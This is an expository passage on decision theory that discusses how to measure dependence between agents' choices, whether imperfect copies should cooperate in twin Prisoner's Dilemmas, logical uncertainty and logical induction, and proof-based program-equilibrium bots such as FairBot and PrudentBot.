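None of these distances says how much one agent's choice should change expectations about the other's. Dependence measures that directly:

C = P(they cooperate | I cooperate) − P(they cooperate | I defect).

C runs from −1 to 1. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by G, an evidential decision theorist expects to get G × C − 1 more by cooperating than by defecting, so C is the only fact about similarity she needs. An observer can apply the formula for C to two other agents by replacing "I" with A and "they" with B.

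As the AlienDT case showed, a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee dependence. Suppose two agents each cooperate 90% of the time, independently of each other. Both cooperate with probability 0.81 and both defect with probability 0.01, so they agree 82% of the time, mostly because both usually cooperate. But each cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever the other does, so C = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

When both agents cooperate with the same probability p and agree at rate a, the two quantities are related by

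C = 1 − (1 − a) / (2p(1 − p)).

The numerator, 1 − a, is how often they actually disagree, and the denominator is how often two independent agents with the same habits would disagree. Statisticians use the same correction for chance, under the name of Cohen's kappa, to judge whether two doctors reading the same scans agree more than they would by luck. An agreement rate of 82% can therefore go with very different values of C:

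| Each agent cooperates | Agreement if independent | C when they agree 82% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 0.64 |
| 70% of the time | 58% | 0.57 |
| 80% of the time | 68% | 0.44 |
| 90% of the time | 82% | 0 |

This is awkward for a seller who deals mostly with honest buyers. Nearly all of them pay, so their behavior matches, but she can learn little from the record about whether they would default together. Defaults are the informative cases, and she has few of them.

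Dependence also makes a bad metric. Since a larger C means a closer tie, the natural distance is 1 − C, but this puts an exact copy that tosses its own coin at distance 1 from the original. For an agent that is certain to cooperate, the distance to any other agent is undefined, because the probability of what others do if it defects is undefined. The distance needn't be symmetric either. In the earlier case where B defects whenever A does and on many other occasions, if A cooperates 90% of the time and B 50%, C is about 0.56 from A's side, since B cooperates in five-ninths of the cases where A cooperates and in none of the others. From B's side it is only 0.2, since A defects in 20% of the cases where B defects and in none of the others.

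The triangle inequality fails too, which matters more, because it means that inferences can't be chained from one agent to the next. For example, three agents, A, B and E, each choose whether to cooperate on the same twenty occasions. A cooperates on two. B cooperates on those two and on nine of the other eighteen, so C from A to B is 0.5. E cooperates on only those nine, so C from B to E is 0.82. But E never cooperates when A does, and C from A to E is −0.5. Chaining the two positive values would wrongly suggest that A's cooperation is a fairly good sign of E's.

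Unlike the other measures, C also depends on what the person using it knows. The longer the seller's record of B's own dealings, the less the seller usually learns about B from A's conduct. So a pair of procedures has no single value of C, and C is very hard to estimate for two strangers facing an unfamiliar choice.

People seem to act as if C were positive. In *Isn't everyone like me?*, Rubinstein and Salant (2016) propose that players who choose an action tend to expect it from others more than players who choose something else do. They looked for this in a two-player game where players who maximise their own payoff should show the opposite pattern. But the tendency concerns beliefs, and people can believe that others resemble them without any real dependence. They may even form the belief after choosing, to justify the choice.

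### An Othello player and an earlier self

Few people have measured how alike two real decision-makers are with this question in mind. *self similarity experiment* describes one such measurement, by an Othello player interested in cooperation between similar agents across a large universe. The player reasoned that a person is more like their self of a few years earlier than like almost anyone else, so agreement with an earlier self might give a rough upper bound on agreement between two people.

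In 2020, the player revisited positions from 20 games they had played against a computer in September 2015, with the later moves hidden. For each position, the player wrote down the move they would now make and every other move that seemed plausible. The player skipped some positions to save time and discarded six because of misclicks, which left 144. Positions had nine legal moves on average. The 2020 choice matched the 2015 move in 57% of positions, and the 2015 move was among the plausible ones in 76%.

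Raw percentages exaggerate the likeness, because some matches happen by luck and some moves are forced. The player therefore devised two scores that correct for chance. In "peculiarity", a match adds the probability that a random legal move would have missed, and a mismatch subtracts the probability that a random legal move would have matched. So a match among ten legal moves adds 0.9, a mismatch when there are two legal moves subtracts 0.5, and a forced move adds 0. Someone moving at random would average zero. "Plausibility" works the same way but counts a match whenever the 2015 move was among the plausible ones, so a player who calls half the board plausible gains little from each match. Peculiarity was 0.41 and plausibility was 0.52. Both scores can in principle run from −1 to 1, but 1 isn't quite reachable, since even a match among nine moves adds only 0.89.

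Tobias Baumann had earlier tried something similar with chess games from the previous month. He expected to repeat about 80% of his moves but repeated 10 out of 25 (40%). He attributed this mostly to differences in context, such as the time of day or not being in a real game. His result isn't directly comparable to the Othello player's 57%, because Baumann left out positions where the best move was obvious.

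The player listed several possible biases, some of which would raise the score. The most worrying was a habit of thinking that the 2015 self was more cautious and had probably chosen the safer move. A larger problem with reading 57% as self-similarity is that Othello has best moves, and the player found one in 62% of positions in 2015 and 54% in 2020. Two strangers of the same strength would also agree often, because both were looking for the best move. The peculiarity score corrects for random play but not for competent play. The player suggested repeating the test with positions from other people's games, which would show how much of the agreement is specific to this player.

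The result is also an agreement rate, so it doesn't measure how much a choice made today should change the player's opinion of what the 2015 self did. The player also suspected that people agree more about what makes a good Othello move than about what makes a good decision theory, so agreement on whether to cooperate could well be lower.

### Goodman's objection

The philosopher Nelson Goodman would have thought the search for a general measure hopeless. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), he argues that "similar" has almost no content until someone says in what respect. Any two things share some property, so requiring only one shared property would make everything similar to everything else, while requiring every property to match would make no two things similar.

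Counting shared properties doesn't show how similar two procedures are. Goodman treats a property as the class of things that have it. In a universe of three things, any two belong together to exactly two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. In a universe of n things, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so A has as many properties in common with any other object as with a renamed copy of itself.

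A measure that counts only important properties depends on who is making the comparison. Goodman gives the example of luggage at an airport check-in. A spectator notices shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the passengers care about each bag's owner and destination. He also imagines three glasses, two with colourless liquid and one with bright red. The colourless pair look most alike, but one holds hydrochloric acid and the other holds water, while the red glass holds dyed water. To a thirsty person who knows this, the two glasses of water are more alike.

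The thirsty man's situation also suggests the reply, because the decision he has to make settles which properties matter. The seller is in the same position. She wants to know whether B will pay this bill, and once she has said so, average disagreement over orders like this one is a definite number, and so is C. These numbers change from one decision to another, but that is no more an objection to them than it is to a price that changes with the quantity.

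Goodman anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that judgements of similarity are clear enough when context limits them, but added that the word "similar" becomes superfluous once we name the respect in which things are similar. Saying that two bags are similar in weighing 20 kilos just means that they both weigh 20 kilos. The seller can accept this, because if she knows the probability that B pays given that A didn't, she doesn't also need the claim that A and B are alike.

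Another of Goodman's strictures is harder to answer. He points out that the future will certainly resemble the past in some way, but it is difficult to know which. In his example, the points on a graph all fall on a straight line, but they also fall on many curves, and wherever the next point lands, one of those curves passes through it. Similarly, a record of small orders fits both A's rule and the altered copy's. The seller's decision determines which outcome she cares about, but she needs some idea of how B works to know which past orders are evidence about it.

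### Acting alike from different positions

So far "the same action" has had an obvious meaning, because both agents either pay or don't. When agents are in different positions, someone has to decide which of one agent's actions corresponds to which of the other's. *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo, 2026) shows how much depends on that decision. It studies agents who follow a moral rule under which each picks the strategy that would be best for her if everyone else acted as she did.

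In his example, two players have incomes of 1 and 3. Each contributes part of her income to a public good and keeps the rest. A player's payoff is the total contribution multiplied by what she keeps. If each maximises her own payoff, player 1 contributes nothing and player 2 contributes 1.5. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing her own contribution alone. It is inefficient, since both could do better by contributing differently.

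Now suppose each player asks what would happen if the other acted likewise. If acting alike means contributing the same amount, they disagree, because player 1 would want both to give 0.5 and the richer player 2 would want both to give more. If it means contributing the same share of income, they agree. When each gives a share s, the total is 4s, player 1's payoff is 4s(1 − s), and player 2's is three times that, so both want s to be one half. The outcome is efficient, but player 1 ends up worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

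Grillo proposes instead that contributions are alike when they give both players the same gain over the Nash equilibrium. Each player then looks for the pair of contributions with the largest equal gain, and both find the same one:

| What counts as acting alike | Player 1 gives | Player 2 gives | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such reasoning (Nash equilibrium) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
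| Same share of income | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Same gain over the equilibrium | 0.1875 | 1.8125 | 1.625 | 2.375 |

The last rule leaves both players 0.125 better off than the equilibrium, but some contributions have no counterpart and others have two. If player 2 gives 1, no contribution from player 1 makes their gains equal. If player 1 gives 0.1875, player 2 can act alike by giving either 1.8125, which benefits both, or 0.1875, which harms both equally. Grillo has the players select the counterpart that is better for both. The rule also assumes that the two players' payoffs can be compared on a common scale, which many economists would dispute.

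He then proves a more general result. For any efficient outcome that leaves everyone better off than the equilibrium, some definition of acting alike allows players who follow the moral rule to reach it. Under this definition, strategies are alike if they bring every player the same fraction of the way, in payoffs, to the chosen outcome. Grillo acknowledges that the players must first agree on the target, which already takes some coordination. Likeness therefore does little to select an outcome, because choosing the definition of "alike" nearly settles it. Similarly, Oesterheld and colleagues show that when agents receive a difference signal, which cooperative outcomes can be equilibria depends on how the difference is measured.

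Grillo's players can adopt whichever definition they like, because they are following a moral rule, and the definition of acting alike can be part of the rule. An evidential decision theorist in player 1's place can't do this, because she needs to know how likely player 2 is to give 1.8125 if she gives 0.1875. That probability depends on how player 2 decides, and adopting a definition under which the two contributions match doesn't raise it.

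## Imperfect copies

Evidential and functional decision theorists both cooperate with an exact copy, but few real copies are exact. An imperfect copy is an agent whose decision procedure is very similar to another agent's but not identical.

Suppose someone copies an agent, A, on Monday night. On Tuesday, A handles routine orders, while the copy, B, deals with a partner who promises to cooperate and then defects. When A and B meet in Yudkowsky and Soares's million-dollar twin dilemma on Wednesday, they run the same code, but only B remembers the defection.

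Passages in three papers suggest that a small difference between two agents weakens the case for cooperating only a little, but none of these passages explains why a near-copy's output should change when one's own does. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), it seems prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is guaranteed to take the same action as you 90% of the time. Because the guarantee holds whatever you do, dependence is 0.8 (0.9 minus 0.1). In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the functional agent expects the other player to match her because that player runs "(a close approximation of) my algorithm". According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), if two agents' decisions are 80% correlated, setting one's own output to "cooperate" makes the opponent cooperate with probability 0.8.

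### The argument that functional decision theory defects

Sylvester Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* that it would not change. Kollin works mainly with updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, but applies the argument to both. It has five steps:

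1. The ideal theory needs more computation than any real agent has, so real agents approximate it. One might estimate payoffs by random sampling, and another might plan by rules of thumb.
2. Two agents will almost certainly approximate it differently, if only because one has more computing power. Kollin treats a procedure as a huge table that lists an action for every situation. Different approximations give different tables, and so different mathematical facts.
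3. Both tables derive from the ideal theory, but neither derives from the other.
4. A functional agent evaluates an action by an intervention: it supposes that its own procedure gives a certain output, changes whatever follows from that, and holds everything else fixed.
5. The other agent's table doesn't follow from its own, so the other agent's action stays fixed. Defecting then pays $1,000 more whatever the other does. Both agents defect.

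On this account, B's memory breaks the link however we classify it. If the memory is part of B's procedure, A and B have different tables. If it is an input, they share a table but look up different rows, and changing one row needn't change the other.

Kollin compares the functional agent to a causal decision theorist who believes that any physically identical copy is her. She would cooperate with a perfect copy because its action would be her own. But if one of the rooms were painted a slightly different colour, she would no longer regard the copy as herself and so would not cooperate.

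The fourth step is the least secure, because nobody has a full account of how mathematical facts follow from one another. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents the twin's policy as a logical consequence of the agent's own, and notes that this requires something like a formal theory of logical causality. Kollin also admits to not understanding the notion well, and relies on the intuition that one statement causes another if it comes first in a proof and helps establish the other. Kollin holds that a near-copy's output stays fixed and defenders hold that it changes, but neither side can prove its claim without a better theory.

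In *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether changing your algorithm would change your brother's, or even that of an almost exact copy. On this view, functional decision theory gives no advice about near-copies. It would also give none in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor ran an exact simulation.

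### Conditional probabilities instead of interventions

To fix this, Kollin replaces the intervention with a conditional probability and keeps the rest of the theory. A then asks how likely B is to cooperate *given* that A's approximation outputs "cooperate". The two outputs are correlated because they have a common source.

For example, suppose each approximation gives the ideal theory's answer with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent. If A thinks the ideal answer is equally likely to be "cooperate" or "defect", B will cooperate with probability 0.82 if A does and 0.18 if A doesn't. The dependence, C, is the difference between these, 0.64, so A expects to gain $639,000 by cooperating. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention calculates from the same facts that cooperating would lose it $1,000.

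Under this rule, B's memory makes a difference of degree. If the betrayal left B only 70% likely to give the ideal answer, C would fall to 0.32, which is still far above the 0.001 that A needs in this game.

But the correlation depends on A's being unsure of the ideal answer:

| A's probability that the ideal answer is "cooperate" | C |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.39 |
| 99% | 0.07 |
| 99.99% | 0.0007 |

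In the last row, C is too low for cooperation even with a million dollars at stake. Once A knows what the common source recommends, it learns nothing more about B from its own action. Decision theorists call this screening off, and Kollin lists its absence as a condition for the remedy to work. One online commenter thought that evidential agents defect against twins much more readily than people suppose, because an agent learns something from its own action only if the other party knows something about that action that the agent doesn't. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would already know the ideal answer, so it would learn nothing this way.

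The remedy also gives up a verdict that attracted people to functional decision theory, that an agent should smoke in the lesion case. Bentham's Bulldog points out that the remedy turns the theory into an updateless version of evidential decision theory, so an agent who follows it should refrain from smoking. Restricting the conditional probabilities to other algorithms doesn't help, since an algorithm could check for the lesion and then both damage the agent's health and make her more likely to smoke.

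Kollin finds the lesion case unpersuasive. If the smoker already feels the urge that the lesion produces, smoking gives her no new evidence, so she may as well smoke. If she can't detect the lesion's influence, Kollin thinks she isn't really making a choice. But this defence relies on screening off, which also threatens the case for cooperating with B. If A can feel the leaning towards cooperation that it shares with B, acting on it may give no further evidence about B. Kollin could answer that an agent may know its inclinations without knowing what it will conclude. That is plausible for a hard decision, but less so for one the agent has thought through many times.

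Schwarz had suggested in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the agent could suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option in this problem, rather than suppose a mathematical falsehood. Such agents are possible, so the supposition involves no contradiction. The agent would still have to judge how likely a near-copy is to be the same kind of agent.

The seller can ignore this dispute, since she isn't choosing A's action.

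### Can interventions reach a near-copy?

The simplest way to save interventions is to point out that A and B might have the same procedure. Let q be the probability that they do. Cooperating then changes A's expected payoff by qG − 1. In the million-dollar game G is 1,000, so cooperating raises A's expected payoff if q is above 0.1%. Kollin accepts the principle but thinks q would be too low, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the link. But some of those ways can still be likely, since programmers borrow from each other and copies inherit the original's method. The second step of the argument is convincing for agents that strangers built separately, but less so for an agent and a copy made of it last night.

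Kollin also makes an exception when one agent derives from another. If B's recommendations were A's plus some noise, they would depend on A's, so A's intervention would affect B. The exception doesn't quite fit Wednesday's game, because A has had a day of its own too. Both agents descend from A as it was on Monday, so neither derives from the other.

Another reply is to divide the table, since A and B might both follow the ideal theory exactly in simple situations, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and approximate it only in harder ones. The part they share would then link them. Kollin answers that they would have to divide the situations in exactly the same way, and that disagreement over a single situation would break the link. Treating every row as a separate fact would avoid this, because differences in other rows wouldn't matter, but Kollin doubts that there is a natural finest division,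 especially if situations vary continuously. A reader objected that this takes the rules about logical facts too seriously, because people add such facts to a causal model to predict what will happen when they decide, and can draw the model in whatever way predicts well.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* builds a procedure like this. The agent starts from the causal decision theorist's answer, then looks for a correspondence between its own procedure and something in the world. The correspondence need only cover the decision at hand. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a low offer and have nothing else in common. The agent weights each correspondence by the probability that it holds, and departs from the causal answer only if it expects to gain by doing so. Here B's betrayal matters only as far as it might affect B's choice on Wednesday. A could test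 the correspondence by giving B many different inputs and searching hard for one where their outputs differ. Kollin's objection has little force against this approach, because a difference in some other row doesn't break the correspondence. But A still needs some idea of why the two procedures match.

In one case, an agent can work out without statistics that its twin will choose as it does. A reader replying to Bentham's Bulldog imagined twins in a red room and a blue room. One runs on the programming language C, and the other on a version of C with upper and lower case swapped. The first twin supposes that its procedure cooperates in its own situation. If it swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the record of that computation, the result is still a valid computation, so the procedure also cooperates in the other twin's situation. Translating between the two languages never changes a program's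 behaviour. So if the first twin cooperates, the second does too, and the same reasoning applies to defection.

This method separates harmless memories from harmful ones. Suppose the only thing that happened on Tuesday was that A saw a red van and B saw a blue one. Swapping the colours leaves every step valid, so A can still derive that B will match it. But if the procedure contains a step that lowers trust after a recent betrayal, that step comes out differently for A and B, and the swap no longer gives a valid record. Another defender of functional decision theory similarly distinguishes an agent's decision algorithm from the rest of its mind. Two people in a simple game may do the same short calculation, though they would draw quite different pictures to amuse a child. On this view, the betrayal matters only if B uses it in the calculation.

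Kollin considers another way to restore the link. A knows that B's procedure derives from the ideal theory, so A could act as if it were choosing that theory's output, and expect B to follow to the extent that B approximates the theory well. This fails if both agents do it. Each imagines that it is the ideal agent, playing an approximator that will cooperate because it mistakes itself for the ideal agent, so both defect to exploit the other's mistake.

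### Where smoothness comes from

In 2018, a commenter asked for a smooth metric, and a researcher replied that any smoothness comes from uncertainty. The researcher imagined an oracle that is given two algorithms and the situations they face, and reports with certainty which joint outputs are possible. An agent may still be unsure of the other agent's algorithm, the other's situation and perhaps the oracle's reports. As the agent's probabilities for these change gradually, so does the correlation between the two agents' outputs.

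Suppose B has no memory of a betrayal but has one extra line of code, which makes it defect in game 123,456. The games are numbered from one to a million, and B can see the number but A can't. In game 123,456, B defects whatever A does. In every other game, the oracle would report that A and B either both cooperate or both defect. If A knew which game it was playing, C would be 0 in game 123,456 and 1 in the others, but A doesn't know, so C is 0.999999. The extra line lowers A's expected gain from cooperating from $999,000 to $998,999.

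A loss of one dollar is the kind of smooth result the commenter wanted, but it depends on the oracle comparing the algorithms one situation at a time. If the oracle compared whole tables, as Kollin does, the extra line would make A and B different algorithms in all million games, and A would defect in every one. The researcher didn't know what the oracle would do in general, and worried that on this approach humans might never correlate with anything.

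Yudkowsky defended smoothness in a comment on *Other prespective on resolving the prisoner's dilemma*. Another reader had argued that the case for cooperating is much stronger when a mismatch is impossible than when a match is only 99.99% likely. Yudkowsky replied that reducing a tiny probability of mismatch to zero makes the argument only a tiny bit stronger. This is arithmetically correct if B matches A at that rate whichever action A takes, but Kollin challenges that assumption. A small change to a program might leave the agreement rate near 100% while removing the dependence altogether.

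One way to calculate dependence from how often two agents mismatch is to separate the cases where B follows A's reasoning from those where it doesn't. If B follows A's reasoning with probability 0.95 and otherwise tosses a coin, B matches A 97.5% of the time and C is 0.95. For most imperfect copies, nobody knows how to separate the cases this way. One sceptic imagined a copying machine that deletes a random 0.001% of a person's neurons, and asked how anyone could calculate, even in principle, the chance that the copy matches the original. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this calculation by telling their agents how different they are from each other. Even noisy signals of this kind can restore smoothness in games.

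### Matching beliefs

The betrayal could also matter by changing what B believes. One researcher who tried to spell out how similar two agents must be concluded that they need compatible decision theories, and that each must also think it fairly likely that they form beliefs in the same way and have seen compatible evidence. In his example, John and Arif both follow evidential decision theory, but they can act differently because only John thinks that sharing a theory is enough to tie their choices together. A and B run the same code, so they meet the first two conditions. Whether they meet the third depends on what B learned from the betrayal. A has reason to worry if B learned that agents who reason like A tend to defect, but not if B learned only that one partner was dishonest.

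Another researcher objected that only the beliefs themselves matter, regardless of how the agents formed them. In his example, Alice and Bob use completely different methods and evidence but happen to reach the same beliefs, including the belief that they share all their beliefs and a decision algorithm. If that algorithm follows evidential or functional decision theory, they should cooperate. He granted that in practice people rarely reach the same beliefs without similar methods and evidence.

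The first researcher replied that believing in a link doesn't create one. If Bob always cooperates, Alice might cooperate because she wrongly believes their choices are linked, when she could have done better by defecting. This reply changes the example, since the objector's Bob uses the same algorithm as Alice. But it does show that the objector was asking what Alice should do given her beliefs, while the first researcher was asking whether those beliefs are true. The objector seems right about A's decision on Wednesday, because A can only act on what it believes about B. An outsider who wants to know whether A's choice is evidence about B's has to consider how each agent formed its beliefs.

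### How small doubts can unravel cooperation

Even if A and B have nearly the same beliefs, each may doubt the other and doubt that the other trusts it. In one game with much lower stakes, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 1.4, so a player now needs C to be above 1/1.4, or about 0.71. Each agent remembers between zero and ten betrayals, and an agent that remembers ten always defects. Each knows that the other's count is within one of its own and considers every count in that range equally likely.

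- An agent with nine betrayals thinks there is a one-third chance that the other has ten and will defect regardless. Its C is therefore at most 0.67, and it defects.
- An agent with eight can work this out. It thinks there is a one-third chance that the other has nine and will defect, so it defects too.
- The same reasoning applies to an agent with seven, then six, and so on down to one.
- An agent with none thinks there is an even chance that the other has one and will defect, so its C is at most 0.5. It also defects.

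Two agents who have never been betrayed therefore defect against each other, even though each knows the other remembers at most one betrayal. Here a small difference in memory is enough to start the reverberant doubt that arose in Hofstadter's button game without any actual difference between the players.

The chain is easy to stop at the agent with nine betrayals. In the million-dollar game, a C of 0.67 is more than enough, so that agent has no reason to defect and the doubt never spreads. The agents could also stop the chain by showing each other their memories, because two agents with no betrayals would then know that neither had anything to fear.

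A more general reply is that many differences between agents stop mattering. One participant in an online discussion pointed to Solomonoff inductors, idealised learners that consider every computable explanation of what they see and favour the simpler ones. Two such learners with different starting assumptions come to agree, provided the universe is computable. Similarly, states don't study each other's reasoning in detail, but assume that other states share basic goals such as not being "consumed in a ball of fire". The same participant also noted that cooperation might be fragile, because an agent that is unsure whether it needs to prepare for a hostile opponent will prepare, which leaves its opponent unsure whether to prepare in turn.

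The argument that A and B will converge works better when they differ in their starting assumptions than when they differ in their memories. As they see more of the world, a single betrayal will have less effect on their estimates of how often partners defect, but by Wednesday B has had only a day to gather more evidence.

The unravelling also depends on how strictly we treat common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two agents with no betrayals each know that neither is close to ten, but this isn't common knowledge, because each can imagine the other imagining an agent with two betrayals, who could imagine one with three, and so on up to ten. *Contra common knowledge* discusses a coordination problem in which staying home is the only equilibrium under common knowledge, and points out that people needn't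 stay home if we drop that assumption.

People don't seem to follow such chains very far. In three experiments, 802 participants played a game in pairs. Coordinating for the highest payoff required common knowledge of a fact, which the players could never attain. Even when they shared only a few levels of knowledge about what the other knew, players acted as though they had common knowledge and reported similar certainty, despite significant penalties.

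## Agents that cannot foresee what their own procedure will do

An agent can treat its own choice as evidence about an imperfect copy only while it doesn't know what it will choose. Real agents are often in this position, even when they have a program's full code, because they haven't had time to work out what the code does. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of ignorance.

### Logical omniscience

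An agent is logically omniscient if it knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including the output of any program whose code and input it has. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the digits of π to show that probability theory requires this. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, in the logician's sense that the first can't be true while the second is false. Probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it hasn't calculated the digit.

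*Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out that probabilities respecting all of logic must give probability 1 to whatever a program actually outputs. No program can compute such probabilities, so no real agent has them.

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about what a known program will do. The seller has empirical uncertainty if she does not know what bill A will receive, and she has to look at the bill to resolve it. She has logical uncertainty if she knows the bill but has not worked through A's code, and she can resolve this by thinking.

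Now suppose an omniscient observer knows both programs and everything they will read, and that neither program uses randomness. She already knows whether A pays and whether B pays. To calculate dependence, C, she must compare the case where A pays with the case where it doesn't. She learns nothing from one of these cases, and the other has probability zero, so C is undefined. Knowing that the programs have the same code doesn't help her predict anything. If she were missing some fact about the world, such as an interest rate that both programs use, their outputs could still be correlated for her.

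A limited observer is in a different position. Suppose A pays if the 87,653rd digit of π is even. B calculates a digit by a different formula and also pays if it is even. The seller has computed neither digit. She gives probability q to the two formulas producing the same digit, and if they don't, she treats the digits as unrelated. For her, C equals q, and it changes as she works:

| What the seller has worked out | C |
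|---|---|
| Nothing yet, so she gives the formulas an even chance of agreeing | 0.5 |
| A proof that the formulas agree | 1 |
| The digit itself | undefined |

If she had instead proved that B's formula gives the 87,654th digit, C would have fallen to roughly zero. The programs are the same throughout, so C depends on her uncertainty as well as on the programs. Average disagreement doesn't depend on her uncertainty, so thinking longer changes only her estimate of it.

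This isn't a problem for the seller, because by the time C disappears she knows what B will do and no longer needs A as evidence. But A could lose its reason to cooperate through the same screening off that threatens cooperation between imperfect copies. A is partly protected because the only general way to find out what its procedure outputs is to run it, and by then it has decided.

### Logical induction

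To use C before it knows the answer, an agent needs sensible probabilities for facts it could in principle deduce. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard for these probabilities, based on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement, so a price of 50 cents means 50%. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction outputs theorems one after another.

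Traders look for mistakes in the prices and may use any strategy that a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) program can compute. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard.

A reasoner that meets the standard must learn patterns. Suppose programs A and B always act alike on a long series of orders, but running either program takes years. If the price of "A and B act alike on this order" stayed well below $1, a trader could buy the share every time and profit without limit. The price must therefore approach $1, often long before anyone can run the programs on those orders. Where no fast method finds a pattern, prices settle at the observed frequencies, so a logical inductor assigns a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of π being a 7.

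So a logical inductor can have useful joint beliefs about the outputs of two programs, which the omniscient observer couldn't. But these beliefs alone don't determine how much A's own choice should change its expectations about B. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm does not make decisions, and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. A may face a one-shot dilemma against a stranger long before those guarantees apply.

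Actions that A never takes cause another problem. To decide whether to cooperate, A needs the probability that B defects if A does, which one can find by dividing the price of "A and B both defect" by the price of "A defects". If A always cooperates, both prices fall towards zero, and their ratio could be badly wrong. Traders would have little to gain by correcting it, because a bet on what B does when A defects never pays out.

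A reader once asked a researcher in this field whether anyone had worked out how much weight to give the connection between similar but non-identical agents, and how that weight changes with their similarity. The reader guessed that the connection between any two living people would be negligible. The researcher answered that nobody had worked this out, because there was no good formal account of how changing one algorithm affects a related one. Logical induction doesn't provide such an account.

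### Programs that cooperate only with their copies

Agents can avoid this problem if they can read each other's code. Suppose two programmers each submit a program to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Moshe Tennenholtz studied it again in 2004, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot.

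Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither programmer could do better by submitting a different program, since CliqueBot would defect against it. Tennenholtz called such a pair a *program equilibrium*. A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning because the programmer's choice of code causally affects what the other program reads. She can therefore justify choosing CliqueBot without treating her choice as evidence of anything.

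CliqueBot applies the strictest standard of sameness, cooperating only with programs whose code is identical to its own. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two CliqueBots will both defect if one has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A programmer could add a list of other approved programs, but she would have to work out in advance which ones to approve.

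If each program simulates the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes, because A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot instead searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic (Peano Arithmetic), that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. No program can exploit FairBot unless the axioms prove something false.

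It is hard to guess what two FairBots do against each other. Each seems to be waiting for the other to commit first, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and every one of them answered wrongly at first or gave an invalid argument. In fact the FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

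> If Peano Arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X is true", then it proves X.

Peano Arithmetic's proofs are supposed to be reliable, but by Löb's theorem it can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" only when it can also prove X. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that if X is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so if Peano Arithmetic proved its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction.

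Now let A and B be FairBots, perhaps written by different people, and let X be the statement "A and B both cooperate".

1. Suppose X is provable. Then "A cooperates" and "B cooperates" are each provable, because each follows from X.
2. B cooperates if there is a proof that A does, and A cooperates if there is a proof that B does. So if X is provable, both cooperate, and X is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the two programs' code and elementary logic, so Peano Arithmetic can carry them out. It therefore proves "if X is provable, then X is true".
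4. By Löb's theorem, it proves X.
5. Each FairBot's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate.

The argument can't be turned round to show that both defect, because a FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation and ignores proofs of defection.

The proof doesn't require A and B to resemble each other in any other way. They can be written in different programming languages, and can even search for proofs from different axioms, provided that both sets of axioms can prove a suitable common core. So FairBot needs only a proof about how this particular opponent will treat it, not a similarity score.

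FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect against that program without losing anything. Barasz and colleagues give a facetious example to show why this is a fault. Someone with a cold wonders whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could have mutated and put her in hospital but didn't, so it can be described as having cooperated with her. Few people would feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out and spreading it.

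Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against an unconditional cooperator. The second test needs one extra axiom, that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. To show that FairBot would defect against a defector, PrudentBot has to rule out a proof that the defector cooperates, and such a proof would exist if Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement.

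Within the family of programs that Barasz and colleagues study, some such test is unavoidable. A program that considers only how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, will also cooperate with the unconditional cooperator, because both provably cooperate with it and it can't tell them apart. The second test crudely checks for dependence by showing whether the opponent treats defectors differently.

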